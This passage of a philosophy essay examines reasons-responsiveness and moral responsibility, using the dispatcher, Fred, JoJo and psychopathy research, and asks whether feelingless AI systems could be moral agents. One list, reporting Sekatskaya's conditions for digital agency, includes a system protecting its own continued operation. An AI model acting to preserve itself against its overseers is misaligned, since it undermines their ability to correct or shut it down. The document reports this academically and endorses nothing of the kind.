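| The hospital marks the job as a medical emergency but cannot pay extra | Breaks it | Keeps it | Breaks it |
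| A clinic marks an order of printer paper as a medical emergency and pays nothing extra | Breaks it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| A flood traps a family whom only this van can reach, and nobody will pay or hear about the rescue | Keeps it | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| The driver is wearing a green cap | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

When the hospital pays extra, all three dispatchers break the promise. Taking away the £200 shows that the strategist was interested in the money, and the printer paper shows that the rule-follower was going by the label on the job. The green cap is included because responsiveness to reasons also requires ignoring irrelevant details. A dispatcher who changed her plans because of the cap would be less responsive to reasons.

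Some readers may disagree with an entry in the last column. If the firm were about to go bankrupt, for instance, the £200 might be a good enough reason to delay a bookcase. The criterion does not require anyone to get every case right, and the third dispatcher does more than it requires. Suppose she saw that she ought to send the blood but kept to the schedule because she was afraid of her manager. She would still be responsible for the decision, provided her deliberation could lead her to act on some reason of this kind.

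The choices in the table are also evidence of responsiveness but not proof, since a machine with a list of the six answers could reproduce the last column.

The strategist's column could describe someone who does not see a trapped family as a reason to act, or someone who does but prefers to make money. If the first person recognises no moral reasons at all, he is not moderately responsive, however well he understands financial ones. The second person recognises moral reasons, and he shows that he can react to reasons when he diverts the van for £200. Fischer and Ravizza do not require him to react to a moral reason. He therefore meets their conditions and is responsible for leaving the family in the flood, which seems right because greed does not excuse him.

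### Why a single response is not enough

Fischer at first thought that responsibility required only weak responsiveness. He and Ravizza also start with it as a first approximation in their 1998 book, but they replace it in the third chapter, *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, mainly because of what they call the problem of strange patterns.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain it with a concert ticket. You buy a $50 ticket to hear the Los Angeles Philharmonic. If it had cost $5 million, you would have seen that the price was too high and not bought it, so you are weakly responsive. But suppose you would not have seen that $6 million was too high. Unless something explains this, we should doubt that you are responsible for buying the ticket. A dispatcher who would divert the van to rescue a family of four, but never a family of any other size, would be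 just as puzzling.

Adding more situations in which the agent would decide differently does not solve the problem. In notes to a 2005 paper, McKenna imagines that Edwina's decision about helping Edward would have changed only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song or had smelled of garlic. Her decision would now change in three situations instead of one, but she is no closer to responding sensibly to his need for help.

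This is why moderate responsiveness requires an understandable pattern. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a sane and reasonable interviewer asking the agent afterwards what she would have counted as a sufficient reason. She need not have worked out her answers beforehand, but they have to make sense together and show that she is in touch with reality. The dispatcher could say that she would divert the van for the blood but not for the printer paper because somebody might die without the blood. The pattern may contain some mistakes, and Fischer and Ravizza leave it to judgement how many are too many.

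The standard is vague and depends on what the interviewer can understand. Semler's extraterrestrial, TJ, might respond to reasons in a pattern that seemed obvious to others of its kind but bizarre to us. We would then have to decide whether TJ was out of touch with reality or we were.

The criterion also requires some of the reasons to be moral, which excludes agents who respond only to other kinds of reasons. A clever animal or a very young child may respond quite regularly to food, danger and the prospect of a scolding. Their behaviour makes sense, but they are not fair targets for moral blame because they do not recognise moral demands as reasons. The same is true of the strategist who is blind to moral reasons, even though he can draw up a budget.

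Moderate responsiveness is therefore quite demanding about receptivity, while its standard for reactivity is still very low. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, sets the same low standard for reactivity and a lower one for receptivity, since she does not ask for a pattern. She proposes five conditions for genuine agency in a digital system:

- Self-preservation: the system keeps track of its own continued operation and protects it.
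- Action initiation: it can begin activities by itself, without waiting for a request.
- Psychological continuity: its beliefs, intentions and dispositions carry over from one time to another.
- Weak reasons-responsiveness: in at least some alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would do so.
- A stable personality frame: its higher-level preferences and ways of reasoning stay consistent over time.

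Sekatskaya says that weak responsiveness is sufficient for the fourth condition, but it does not by itself make anything an agent. She points out that a language model may analyse reasons in depth yet do nothing until someone prompts it, whereas every animal that can plan can also start to act.

She cites the definition of weak responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza gave before they revised their view. This need not be a mistake, because they revised it as a condition of moral responsibility and she uses it as a condition of agency. The dispatcher who rescues only families of four is peculiar, but he does act for a reason when he rescues such a family. We can't extend her result to moral agency, though, because her five conditions don't require a system to recognise moral reasons, so the strategist could meet them all.

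She also says that responsiveness does not require superior intelligence, which is true of moderate responsiveness too. A dispatcher can see that a trapped family matters more than a bookcase without being able to find the fastest route to them.

Sekatskaya is less convincing when she suggests that a system able to respond to other people's reasons should also be able to respond to its own. The strategist attends closely to his customers' reasons because they help him predict what people will pay, but he does not take them as reasons for himself.

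### The agoraphobe and the unity of reactivity

Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern of receptivity but only one instance of reactivity. Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors. Fischer and Ravizza quote the case and answer it in *Replies* (2000).

Fred is so afraid of going out that he has not left his house in ten years, despite his family's many attempts to persuade him, and he misses his daughter's wedding. But he fears fire even more. If his house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. Suppose he also fully understands why a father should be there. He is then regularly receptive to reasons, and he would react to them in one situation, the fire, so he satisfies the conditions for moderate responsiveness. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home, because he is not to blame for his phobia and only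 something as frightening as a fire would overcome it.

Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred is responsible but not blameworthy. By "responsible" they mean that he is open to moral assessment for what he did. Someone can be responsible even for a neutral act, such as sharpening a pencil. They think Fred differs from a person with an irresistible urge, or one whose brain someone else controls, because his urge is strong but he could resist it. However, they would not blame him for missing the wedding, because he needed such a drastic incentive to resist.

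The reply captures a difference between Fred and a person under someone else's control. But it makes the criterion less useful, because we often want to know whether someone is responsible in order to know whether we may blame him. Whether we may blame Fred depends on how large an incentive he would have needed, and weak reactivity doesn't depend on that. Fischer and Ravizza suggest that a theory of blame could take the size of the incentive into account.

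They ask for only one reaction because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Some everyday cases support this. If a man says he cannot get up before nine, but gets up at six when he has a plane to catch, we conclude that he could have got up earlier on the other days and did not want to enough.

Other cases suggest the opposite. A hiker may run faster from a bear than she could in any race, and it would be unfair to tell her afterwards that she could have won last year's race. Fear gave her a capacity she ordinarily lacks, and the fire may do the same for Fred. Fischer and Ravizza could say that a different mechanism operates in such cases, so Fred's behaviour in a fire is not evidence about the mechanism that kept him at home. But then they would have to give up the claim that he is responsible,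 unless some other incentive would have led him to leave.

Several philosophers have rejected the claim that reactivity is all of a piece. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015), for example, argues from psychopathy that reactivity divides into at least two systems. Fischer himself later became less attached to the verdict on Fred, and in 2006 he said he was willing to strengthen the reactivity condition so that people with phobias as severe as Fred's would not count as responsible. He suggested thinking of "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction to something as extreme as a fire lies too far out to show that the agent has enough control. He admitted it would be hard to say exactly where the boundary lies.

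The stronger condition could not require people to react reliably, because weak-willed people would then have an excuse whenever they gave in to temptation. The dispatcher who keeps putting off a difficult phone call is responsible for not making it, even if she usually puts such things off. She seems to differ from Fred in that fairly ordinary changes, such as a reminder from a colleague, would get her to do it. As McKenna observes, Fischer and Ravizza could answer the objections by raising the standard for reactivity while keeping it lower than the standard for receptivity.

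### From mechanisms to whole agents

Fischer and Ravizza attribute responsiveness to mechanisms because of cases like that of Jones. Jones could not have responded to his neighbour's need, since the Devil would have stopped him, but his deliberation was capable of responding to it. This approach raises the problem of deciding when two cases involve the same mechanism.

Suppose the dispatcher forgets about the flood at the end of a fourteen-hour shift. If we describe the mechanism as her deliberation, it responds well to reasons, because on most days she would have remembered. If we describe it as her deliberation when exhausted, it may hardly respond at all. We could add details until the description fitted only what happened that afternoon. If earlier causes determined everything she did, a mechanism described that narrowly could never have led to anything else. Fischer and Ravizza do not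 offer a general rule for choosing a description, and rely on our having a natural sense of which mechanism produced an action. Most of us have such a sense about deliberation and hypnosis, but it is less helpful with exhaustion.

Some philosophers would rather speak of responsive agents, because the dispatcher herself sees that a family is in danger, and we blame her if she ignores them. In "Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms" (2013), McKenna tries to build the theory around agents while keeping Frankfurt's conclusion that Jones is responsible. A comparison with fragility suggests how this might work. A wine glass packed in foam will not break if we drop it, but it is still fragile, because the foam has not changed the glass. Similarly, the Devil has not changed Jones, so we can say that Jones himself is responsive to reasons and judge this by what he would do if nobody stood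 ready to interfere.

David Brink and Dana Nelkin also treat responsiveness as a capacity of agents in "Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility" (2013). They start from the idea that it is unfair to blame people who lacked a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Such an opportunity requires the right circumstances and what they call normative competence, which has a cognitive and a volitional side. The cognitive side is the ability to tell right from wrong. The volitional side, which Fred's phobia affects, is the ability to act on that knowledge despite fear, temptation or low spirits.

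On this view, there is no obvious reason to set a much lower standard for reactivity than for receptivity. If it is unfair to blame someone who could not see what was wrong, it seems equally unfair to blame someone who saw it but could not act accordingly. Brink and Nelkin also treat competence as a matter of degree, which fits many hard cases better than a simple yes or no. For example, the exhausted dispatcher may be partly excused for forgetting the flood. However, their appeal to an opportunity to avoid wrongdoing is closer to the principle that Frankfurt attacked, so it will be less attractive to people convinced by the case of Jones.

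Speaking of agents does not fully remove the difficulty about mechanisms, because we still have to decide what belongs to the agent and what is only an obstacle in her way. The Devil is clearly an obstacle, but Fred's phobia could be either. If we count it as part of Fred, he responds badly to reasons for going out. If we count it as an obstacle, like the foam round the glass, he responds to them well but cannot show it. Both descriptions seem to excuse him, though for different reasons. But with exhaustion or a bad temper, whether we blame someone can depend on which description we choose.

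### Failing to see the reason that matters

The pattern of receptivity can have gaps, and Todd and Tognazzini use one to argue against the theory. They imagine that Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. He would not recognise your pain as a reason in any possible situation where the same mechanism operates.

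Tony's mechanism still looks moderately responsive, because he recognises a very wide range of reasons, including moral ones, and acts on many of them. Fischer and Ravizza could say that the gap makes his pattern too strange to be understandable. But the same mechanism is at work when he slaps anyone else, so he would not be responsible for that either, which is hard to accept when he slaps Jessica knowing that her pain counts against it. If they instead call the pattern understandable, he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not have seen what was wrong with it.

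Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs:

- Receptivity could be all of a piece, like reactivity, so that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all. This is implausible, because people do seem to have blind spots.
- Receptivity could be all of a piece within each type of reason. If a friend admits that he should not have broken a promise to Jim, but says he cannot see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we suspect him of being stubborn or dishonest. This would make Tony impossible as first described, but we could imagine instead that he cannot see anyone's pain as a reason, while recognising every other type.
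- The theory could add that the agent must be able to recognise the reason that is actually present. There must be a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is there and he sees it.

They prefer the last repair, which gives the result they want for every version of Tony. It also means we need to know more about an agent than that it has a good record of recognising reasons across many kinds of case, because it may still be unable to recognise the reasons that made this particular action wrong.

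Susan Wolf had already described a more realistic and more disturbing gap when she argued against the view that people are responsible for actions that express their deepest selves. On this view, roughly, an action expresses someone's deepest self if it follows their desires and those desires follow the values they endorse on reflection. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2010) quotes her example of JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up at his father's side, takes him as a model and eventually rules as he did, sending people to prison or to torture on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, his answer is a resounding yes.

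JoJo governs himself as well as most of us do, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. She adds a condition of sanity, the ability to tell right from wrong and to see the world for what it is. On her view, responsible agents can govern their actions by their desires and their desires by their deeper selves, and their deeper selves are sane. She does not require agents to have created their own values. We all got our first values from somewhere, but JoJo differs from most of us because his are badly mistaken and he cannot correct them.

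It is unclear how Fischer and Ravizza's original conditions apply to JoJo. If he recognises no moral reasons, he fails them. But he might well think that he should keep his word to his generals and look after his father in old age, in which case he recognises some moral reasons, in a pattern that his upbringing makes easy to understand. If that is enough, he is responsible for the torture. Under Todd and Tognazzini's extra requirement, he is not responsible if he cannot see his prisoners' suffering as a reason to stop.

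Wolf expected most people to agree with her about JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker tested this on students at Bowling Green State University, who rated how blameworthy a cruel dictator was from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), with 4 meaning "somewhat". Students who were told nothing about his childhood gave an average rating of 5.8, and half of them chose 7. Students who read about JoJo's upbringing, in a country cut off from the outside world, gave an average of 4.77, a statistically significant difference. A terrible upbringing therefore seems to make most people blame someone less, but still blame them.

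These ratings do not show that people reject Wolf's condition, because the description did not say that JoJo was unable to see that torture is wrong. It said that he had taken on his father's values and knew nothing of the outside world. When Faraci and Shoemaker had taught the example earlier, students resisted Wolf's conclusion mainly because they found such an inability hard to believe. Participants who thought that JoJo could have seen that torture is wrong if he had tried would blame him even if they agreed with Wolf about people who could not.

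The same doubt affects Todd and Tognazzini's requirement. It excuses an agent only if he could not have recognised the reason while the same mechanism was operating. A single situation in which JoJo would have noticed what he was doing could therefore be enough to make him responsible. Perhaps he would have noticed if he had seen a childhood friend among the prisoners. Whether there is such a situation depends partly on how broadly we describe his mechanism, and partly on facts about JoJo that are hard to discover, since someone who cannot see a reason may behave just like someone who has never looked for it.

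The doubt has practical consequences because Wolf extends her view to slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists who could not help having the false values their societies gave them. She thinks they were not fully responsible for acting on those values. We cannot assume that the same is true of Huckleberry Finn's neighbours, because we cannot assume that their upbringing made it impossible for them to respond to Jim as a person. Huck grew up among them, and he was responding to Jim that way after some weeks with him on a raft.

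## Recognising and understanding moral reasons, and whether feeling is needed

To respond to Jim as he did, Huck had to notice what capture would mean for Jim, count that as a reason against handing him over, and let it change what he told the two armed men. Semler treats these as three separate parts of responsiveness to moral reasons, and argues that none of them requires feeling. But Huck did feel something for Jim, and many philosophers doubt that a being without feelings could respond to moral reasons at all.

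### Noticing, weighing and choosing

The first ability is to recognise which features of a situation are morally relevant. People often do this by seeing or hearing that someone is in pain, but they can also do so by reasoning or by learning from someone else. The second ability is to treat such a feature as a reason, which means giving it weight for or against an action.

Semler separates the two abilities with the example of Aleks, who has two ways home. Path A is quicker, but if he takes it he will injure a bystander. Path B hurts nobody. If Aleks has the first ability, he identifies the injury as the morally important fact about path A. If he also has the second, he counts the injury against taking that path. He could have the first without the second, like someone who ticks "risk to others" for path A on a safety form and then compares the paths only by their length.

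A person can also understand a moral reason but fail to recognise when it applies. Someone may know that another person's pain is a reason not to do something, but struggle to tell from people's faces when they are in pain. He might walk away from an injured bystander without realising that she was hurt, and be horrified when he found out.

One could object that if Aleks gives the injury no weight, he does not see it as morally relevant, because a morally relevant fact is one that bears on what to do. Perhaps he only knows which facts other people call morally relevant. That may be the better description, but someone can still label a fact correctly without giving it weight, and testing only their labels might not reveal this.

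The third ability is to let reasons regulate one's choice. Semler calls this "regulative control", though Fischer uses that phrase for something else, the freedom to do otherwise. An agent with this ability can weigh competing reasons and change her decision to fit them, and she would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. Suppose she has £100 to divide between two people and gives them £50 each. If she had known that one of them had just stolen £20 from the other, she might have given the thief £30 and the victim £70, which would leave each of them £50 better off than before the theft. Someone who agreed that the theft mattered but could only divide money equally would lack this ability.

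In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, noticing and weighing are both parts of receptivity, and regulating choice is close to reactivity. Separating noticing from weighing is useful because failures of each need different remedies. A man who can't read faces needs someone to tell him when people are in pain, but telling Aleks about the bystander again would not help.

All three abilities depend on having moral concepts, such as wrongness, pain and equality. Semler sets a fairly high standard for having a concept, which requires being able to combine it with other concepts in new ways. Anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A child who can say "hitting is wrong" but cannot apply "wrong" to anything else has learned a phrase rather than the concept. Semler adds that having moral concepts plausibly includes being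 able to tell moral norms from conventional ones.

### Six abilities that make up understanding

Someone might notice moral reasons, weigh them and act on them with very little understanding. Semler imagines a person who does this by following a moral rulebook. Semler compares this person to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by looking up which symbols to send back. Even if no rulebook could cover all of morality, the person following it might manage well with an incomplete one.

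To say what he lacks, Semler uses a list that the philosopher Alison Hills published in 2009. Hills proposed six abilities that a person needs in order to understand why something is so. Suppose Marta is selling her car, whose brakes are failing, and it would be wrong not to tell the buyer because he could be hurt by a danger he has no way of noticing. Marta understands why it would be wrong if she can do the following:

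- Follow someone else's explanation. When a friend says that the buyer won't find out about the brakes until he needs them, Marta sees why this counts against keeping quiet.
- Give the explanation in her own words.
- Draw the conclusion from the explanation. If she learns only that the brakes are failing and that the buyer cannot tell, she concludes that it would be wrong not to warn him.
- Draw a similar conclusion in a similar case. A landlord knows that a boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, which his tenant cannot smell, and Marta concludes that it would be wrong not to warn her.
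- Find the explanation from the conclusion. If she hears only that it would be wrong to keep quiet about something in the car, she points to the brakes and not to the scratch on the door, which the buyer can see for himself.
- Find the explanation in a similar case. If she hears only that the landlord wronged his tenant by keeping quiet, she picks out the boiler and not the ugly wallpaper.

Marta could memorise the explanation about the car and then manage most of the list's items about the car. The items about the landlord are harder to fake, because nobody has explained that case to her.

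Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor ask for more than this, saying that moral agents understand moral life in a "richly embodied" way. Semler replies that few people seem to have an understanding this deep, since even moral philosophers struggle to make their views consistent.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, holds that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills confuses having it with being able to put it into words. We may know at once that a remark was cruel but need an hour to say why. Sliwa also thinks that Hills's list leaves out what people learn from their own experience, as when someone understands disloyalty better after a friend has betrayed him.

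Huck is an awkward case for both accounts. He believes it would be right to turn Jim in, so he does not know that it would be wrong, and he cannot explain why it would be. If Arpaly is right that he deserves credit for protecting Jim, an agent can act for a moral reason without understanding it in either account's sense. But Huck understands many other moral matters. Earlier in the novel he plays a cruel trick on Jim, sees why it was cruel and apologises. His case therefore suggests that an agent need not understand the reason for every action that deserves credit, but it does not show that an agent could do without moral understanding altogether.

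### Relying on a perfect moral adviser

Now suppose Marta has an adviser who is never wrong about morality, and she has good evidence of this. She asks whether she may keep quiet about the brakes, the adviser says no, and she warns the buyer. Most philosophers would say she now knows it would have been wrong to keep quiet. But she does not understand why it would have been wrong if she cannot explain it, or cannot work out what the landlord should do without asking the adviser again.

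Few of us would worry if Marta had relied on an expert to tell her that the brakes were failing, but it seems odd to rely on one to tell her that it is wrong to hide the fault. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses several possible reasons. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony cannot pass it on. Or perhaps Marta ought to seek moral understanding and use it, or will damage her character if she does not.

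The point about character is related to Kant's shopkeeper. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains that someone who does the right thing only because another person told her to is not acting from duty in Kant's sense. Hills suggests that grasping the reasons solves this problem. If Marta sees that the buyer could be hurt, she can warn him for that reason, rather than only because the adviser told her to.

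Still, this doesn't mean Marta should ignore the adviser. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives knowledge at best, and that understanding has value that knowledge lacks, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on reliable testimony. This seems right, because if Marta is unsure what to do and refuses to ask so that she can improve her own understanding, the buyer bears the risk.

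How the adviser teaches also matters. In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes transmission, in which the learner takes a claim on trust and gets second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. An adviser would be propagating if they asked Marta what would happen when the buyer first had to brake hard. Marta could then reach the conclusion herself, and perhaps apply it to the boiler.

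*Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* argues that someone can meet the intellectual conditions for understanding why an act is wrong and still need another person's moral testimony. To do without it, she may also need to understand the moral property itself, as it appears in that kind of action. For example, she might correctly explain that a joke was degrading because it mocked a man's disability, but understand degradation so poorly that she has to ask whether the next joke is degrading.

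Marta can be a moral agent even when she does not understand what she is doing. She follows the adviser because she wants to do what is right, and Semler holds that believing an act is right and wanting to do what is right are together enough for acting for a moral reason. The more serious case is someone who defers about everything and would follow any adviser just as readily. The moral decisions then seem to come from the adviser.

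### Psychopathy and the moral/conventional task

A swindler could have all six of Hills's abilities and use them to predict which lies his victims would find hardest to forgive. Psychologists have tried to find out whether people with psychopathy are like this swindler, who knows what is wrong but doesn't care, or whether they fail to grasp moral wrongness.

Many of their studies use the moral/conventional task, which was first developed for children. Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three will say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that hitting another child would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Researchers also ask how serious each act is and why it is wrong. They expected people to judge moral wrongs as more serious than conventional ones, wrong regardless of authority, and wrong because they hurt someone.

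These signs do not always go together. Levy points out that pinching someone hurts, but is probably less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. Boxers can also waive their right not to be punched. A person who fails the task may therefore lack only part of ordinary moral thinking.

In 1995, James Blair gave the task to a small group of people. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes them as psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. They had trouble telling the two kinds of wrong apart. Blair attributed this to a lack of empathy, since the rule against hitting may look like any other rule to someone who is not moved by other people's suffering.

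Blair's patients tended to say that breaches of convention were wrong whatever anyone said. This is a problem for the explanation, because we would expect someone who sees morality as just another set of rules to make the opposite mistake and say that hitting is acceptable if the authorities allow it. Blair suggested that the patients condemned everything because they were in custody and wanted to look reformed. This may be true, but then we can learn little from their answers about what they thought. Others have suggested that people with psychopathy regard all rules as moral.

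In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) studied 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. They told participants that half of the acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which ones. This was meant to keep prisoners who wanted to look reformed from putting every act in the moral category. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others.

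Levy thinks this result shows less than it seems to. On his account, Blair asked people what they themselves thought was wrong, while the new version asked what most people would think. An anthropologist can predict which acts a community will condemn without condemning them herself. Participants were also told that exactly half the acts were moral wrongs, so in a list of ten, someone sure of the five conventional acts could get the rest by elimination. Levy adds that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, as one might expect if participants were working out how other people use moral words.

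Clinicians score psychopathy on several groups of traits, one of which, the affective facet, includes shallow emotion and lack of remorse. According to Levy, prisoners who scored higher on this facet did worse, although total psychopathy score made no difference. This fits Blair's idea that empathy helps people recognise moral wrongs, but it does not establish it, because some other feature of these prisoners might explain both their higher scores and their worse performance.

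Research on young offenders is similarly hard to interpret. In a study of 115 boys in secure care or young offenders' institutions in north-west England, those with strong psychopathic traits could tell moral from conventional wrongs in some respects, but not reliably by asking whether an authority could permit the act. Levy infers from this that there are other ways of learning which acts count as moral wrongs, though he leaves open whether the boys had moral knowledge or only knowledge about morality.

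Some researchers have tested these possibilities separately. In a study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, American online workers responded to moral dilemmas, some saying whether they themselves found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others both in what they accept and in what they think society accepts. By contrast, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reports that, among 102 students, psychopathic traits affected what people said they would do but not what they judged to be right. Neither group consisted of offenders diagnosed with psychopathy, so it is unclear how far the results apply to Blair's patients.

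The kind of harm may also matter. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas mostly test abstract principles, which people can apply without responding to anyone's distress. It reports that psychopathic traits affect moral judgements when researchers ask specifically about causing distress. Someone might know that breaking a person's arm is wrong but see much less wrong with terrifying him.

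The conflict between Blair's study and the 2012 study therefore leaves the main question unanswered. An offender who sorts the acts correctly may believe that hitting is wrong, or only know that other people say so. Even if he believes it, he may, like Aleks with the safety form, give the victim's pain no weight when deciding what to do. A sorting task cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the offender would give the same answers in each case.

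Philosophers also disagree about whether people with psychopathy would be to blame if they knew the rules but did not appreciate the reasons behind them. Some would still blame them, because their actions show complete disregard for other people. Levy would largely excuse at least some of them. He argues that they do not fully grasp what it is to harm a person, partly because they have difficulty with mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future. He concludes that the harm they intend is at most like the harm we intend when we hurt an animal that is not a person. A difficulty with memory and imagination seems weak support for such a strong claim, since a robber with that difficulty may still understand that his victim has plans for the money.

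### Empathy in psychopathy and autism

People with psychopathy are conscious and can feel pain. If they are not moral agents, consciousness is not sufficient for moral agency, but it might still be necessary. Some philosophers think people with psychopathy lack empathy, and compare them with autistic people to find out whether empathy is necessary for moral agency.

Semler describes two arguments from this comparison. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that moral agency does not require empathy, because autistic people lack it but still deliberate and make judgements about morality. Elisa Aaltola replied in 2014 by distinguishing cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone else is thinking or feeling, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. According to the research she relies on, autistic people tend to have less cognitive empathy but plenty of affective empathy, while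 people with psychopathy have the reverse. For example, someone with psychopathy may quickly see that a colleague is frightened and feel nothing about it, while an autistic person may miss the signs but be upset on finding out. Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy.

If she is right, moral agency requires consciousness, because nobody can share a feeling without feeling anything. But Semler offers two other explanations of the evidence. People with psychopathy may be bad moral agents, who understand what is wrong but lack the motivation to avoid it. Or they may fall short of moral agency because they have trouble governing themselves rationally, not because they don't share other people's feelings.

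The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the two groups differ in many ways besides empathy and the people within each group vary a great deal. Even a perfect comparison would show only what humans need, and another kind of being might care about people's distress in some other way. Semler imagines an agent with excellent cognitive empathy and no affective empathy, and thinks it could take every relevant fact about other people's feelings into account, though she acknowledges that no such agent exists.

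### Whether deliberation presupposes consciousness

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma argues that moral agency requires consciousness, and his argument does not depend on empathy. He says that moral agency is generally thought to require the capacities to choose one's acts freely and to know right from wrong. The second capacity includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant and applying it correctly to clear cases. For example, one must see that pointing a loaded gun at someone and pulling the trigger falls under the principle against harming people.

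None of these conditions mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks it reasonable to believe that each presupposes it. Semler reads him as claiming that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. The claim is intuitive. Someone wondering whether to report a colleague pictures the colleague's face and may lie awake over the decision, and it is hard to imagine that process without anyone experiencing it.

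However, "consciousness" can mean either phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or access consciousness, which an agent has of any information it can use in reasoning, memory and other mental processes. Semler agrees that moral agents need access consciousness, since nobody can weigh a fact that is unavailable to their reasoning. But this does not show that the reasoning must feel like anything. She illustrates the difference with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experiences. It screams and pulls its hand off a hot stove but feels no pain. It could also go through all the steps of deciding whether to report a colleague.

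A defender of Himma could reply that these steps would not be deliberation if the zombie experienced nothing. We may ordinarily use the word that way, but the defender would then need to explain why moral agency requires deliberation in that sense rather than the zombie's version.

Himma also argues that it makes sense to praise or censure only beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. Semler agrees that praise meant to make someone happy is pointless if the recipient cannot be happy. But we can also think that someone deserves credit without telling her, as we do when we admire a rescuer who has died. Semler thinks that a being without feelings could deserve credit in this sense if it helped a stranger because helping was right.

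### Véliz's argument from feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives a more specific reason why feeling might be necessary. She is mainly concerned with sentience, the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. Her central argument can be put like this:

1. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
2. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
3. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
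4. So a being that feels nothing is not a moral agent.

To support the first premise, Véliz describes feeling as an internal laboratory for moral decisions. When we imagine injuring someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch. When we imagine making a friend happy, we enjoy the prospect, partly because we know how pleasant happiness is. A machine without feelings might have a list of "values", each with a number showing its importance, but nothing on the list would matter to it.

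Véliz's second premise depends on her view of what a reason is. She holds that, for moral agents, a reason is something we care about because we understand its moral significance. She imagines a moral zombie, which behaves as a moral agent does but feels nothing, standing on someone's foot. The person says that it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to the reason the person gave. The words made it move, but she thinks it does not know why staying there was bad.

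Semler also accepts the third premise, which is part of her definition of moral agency. The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. To apply it to AI systems, Véliz adds that they do not feel. She admits she cannot prove this, but says she cannot prove it about rocks either, and that we have too little evidence to think AI systems feel.

Véliz also argues that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This was reasonable for the systems she discusses, such as programs that find customers for poor-quality colleges, but it is less convincing for language models, which often change an answer when people argue with them. Such a change does not show that a model values anything, but it means Véliz can no longer assume that arguments make no difference to a machine.

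The obvious counterexample is a person with psychopathy, who can feel pain but does not seem to care about anyone else's. Véliz answers that she claims only that feeling is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Moral emotions such as guilt and compassion may also be necessary, and they require sentience. She cites evidence that people with psychopathic traits who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that their insensitivity to pain may contribute to their insensitivity to other people's suffering. This correlation supports a connection between the two in humans, but it cannot show what a being that had never felt anything could understand.

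Véliz also worries that if people blame algorithms, the designers and companies behind them may escape blame. This practical concern is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine a moral agent, but it is not evidence that the machine isn't one.

### Semler's replies

Semler holds that valuing need not involve feeling. If Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, she need not feel anything in wanting it. Her desire combines with her belief that the marker is on the desk and leads her to reach for it. On a widely held view that goes back to Hume, a desire is a state that combines with beliefs in this way to produce action. If that view is right, a being without feelings could have desires, including the desire for other people to be well. Semler suggests that such a being might care less about itself than we do, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires.

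Both sides can appeal to Hume. Véliz takes from him the idea that beliefs alone do not move us to act morally and that we also need sentiments. Semler uses a Humean account of desire, which accepts that beliefs need help but says that anything playing the right role can provide it. Véliz could answer that wanting a marker is a poor model for valuing a person. We want the marker only as a means, and if we ask what Thea ultimately wants, we may arrive at something she would enjoy. Semler considers this and replies that Thea may want to share her knowledge, which is an abstract aim with no particular feeling attached.

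Véliz also says that an agent can respond to reasons only if it feels their pull. Semler accepts that many human decisions work this way, and that people without feelings might find it hard to notice moral problems quickly. But we sometimes make decisions when we feel nothing in particular or when our feelings pull equally in both directions, and we do not call those decisions unresponsive to reasons. Feelings also mislead us. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might act more ethically than soldiers because they would not be frightened or frustrated.

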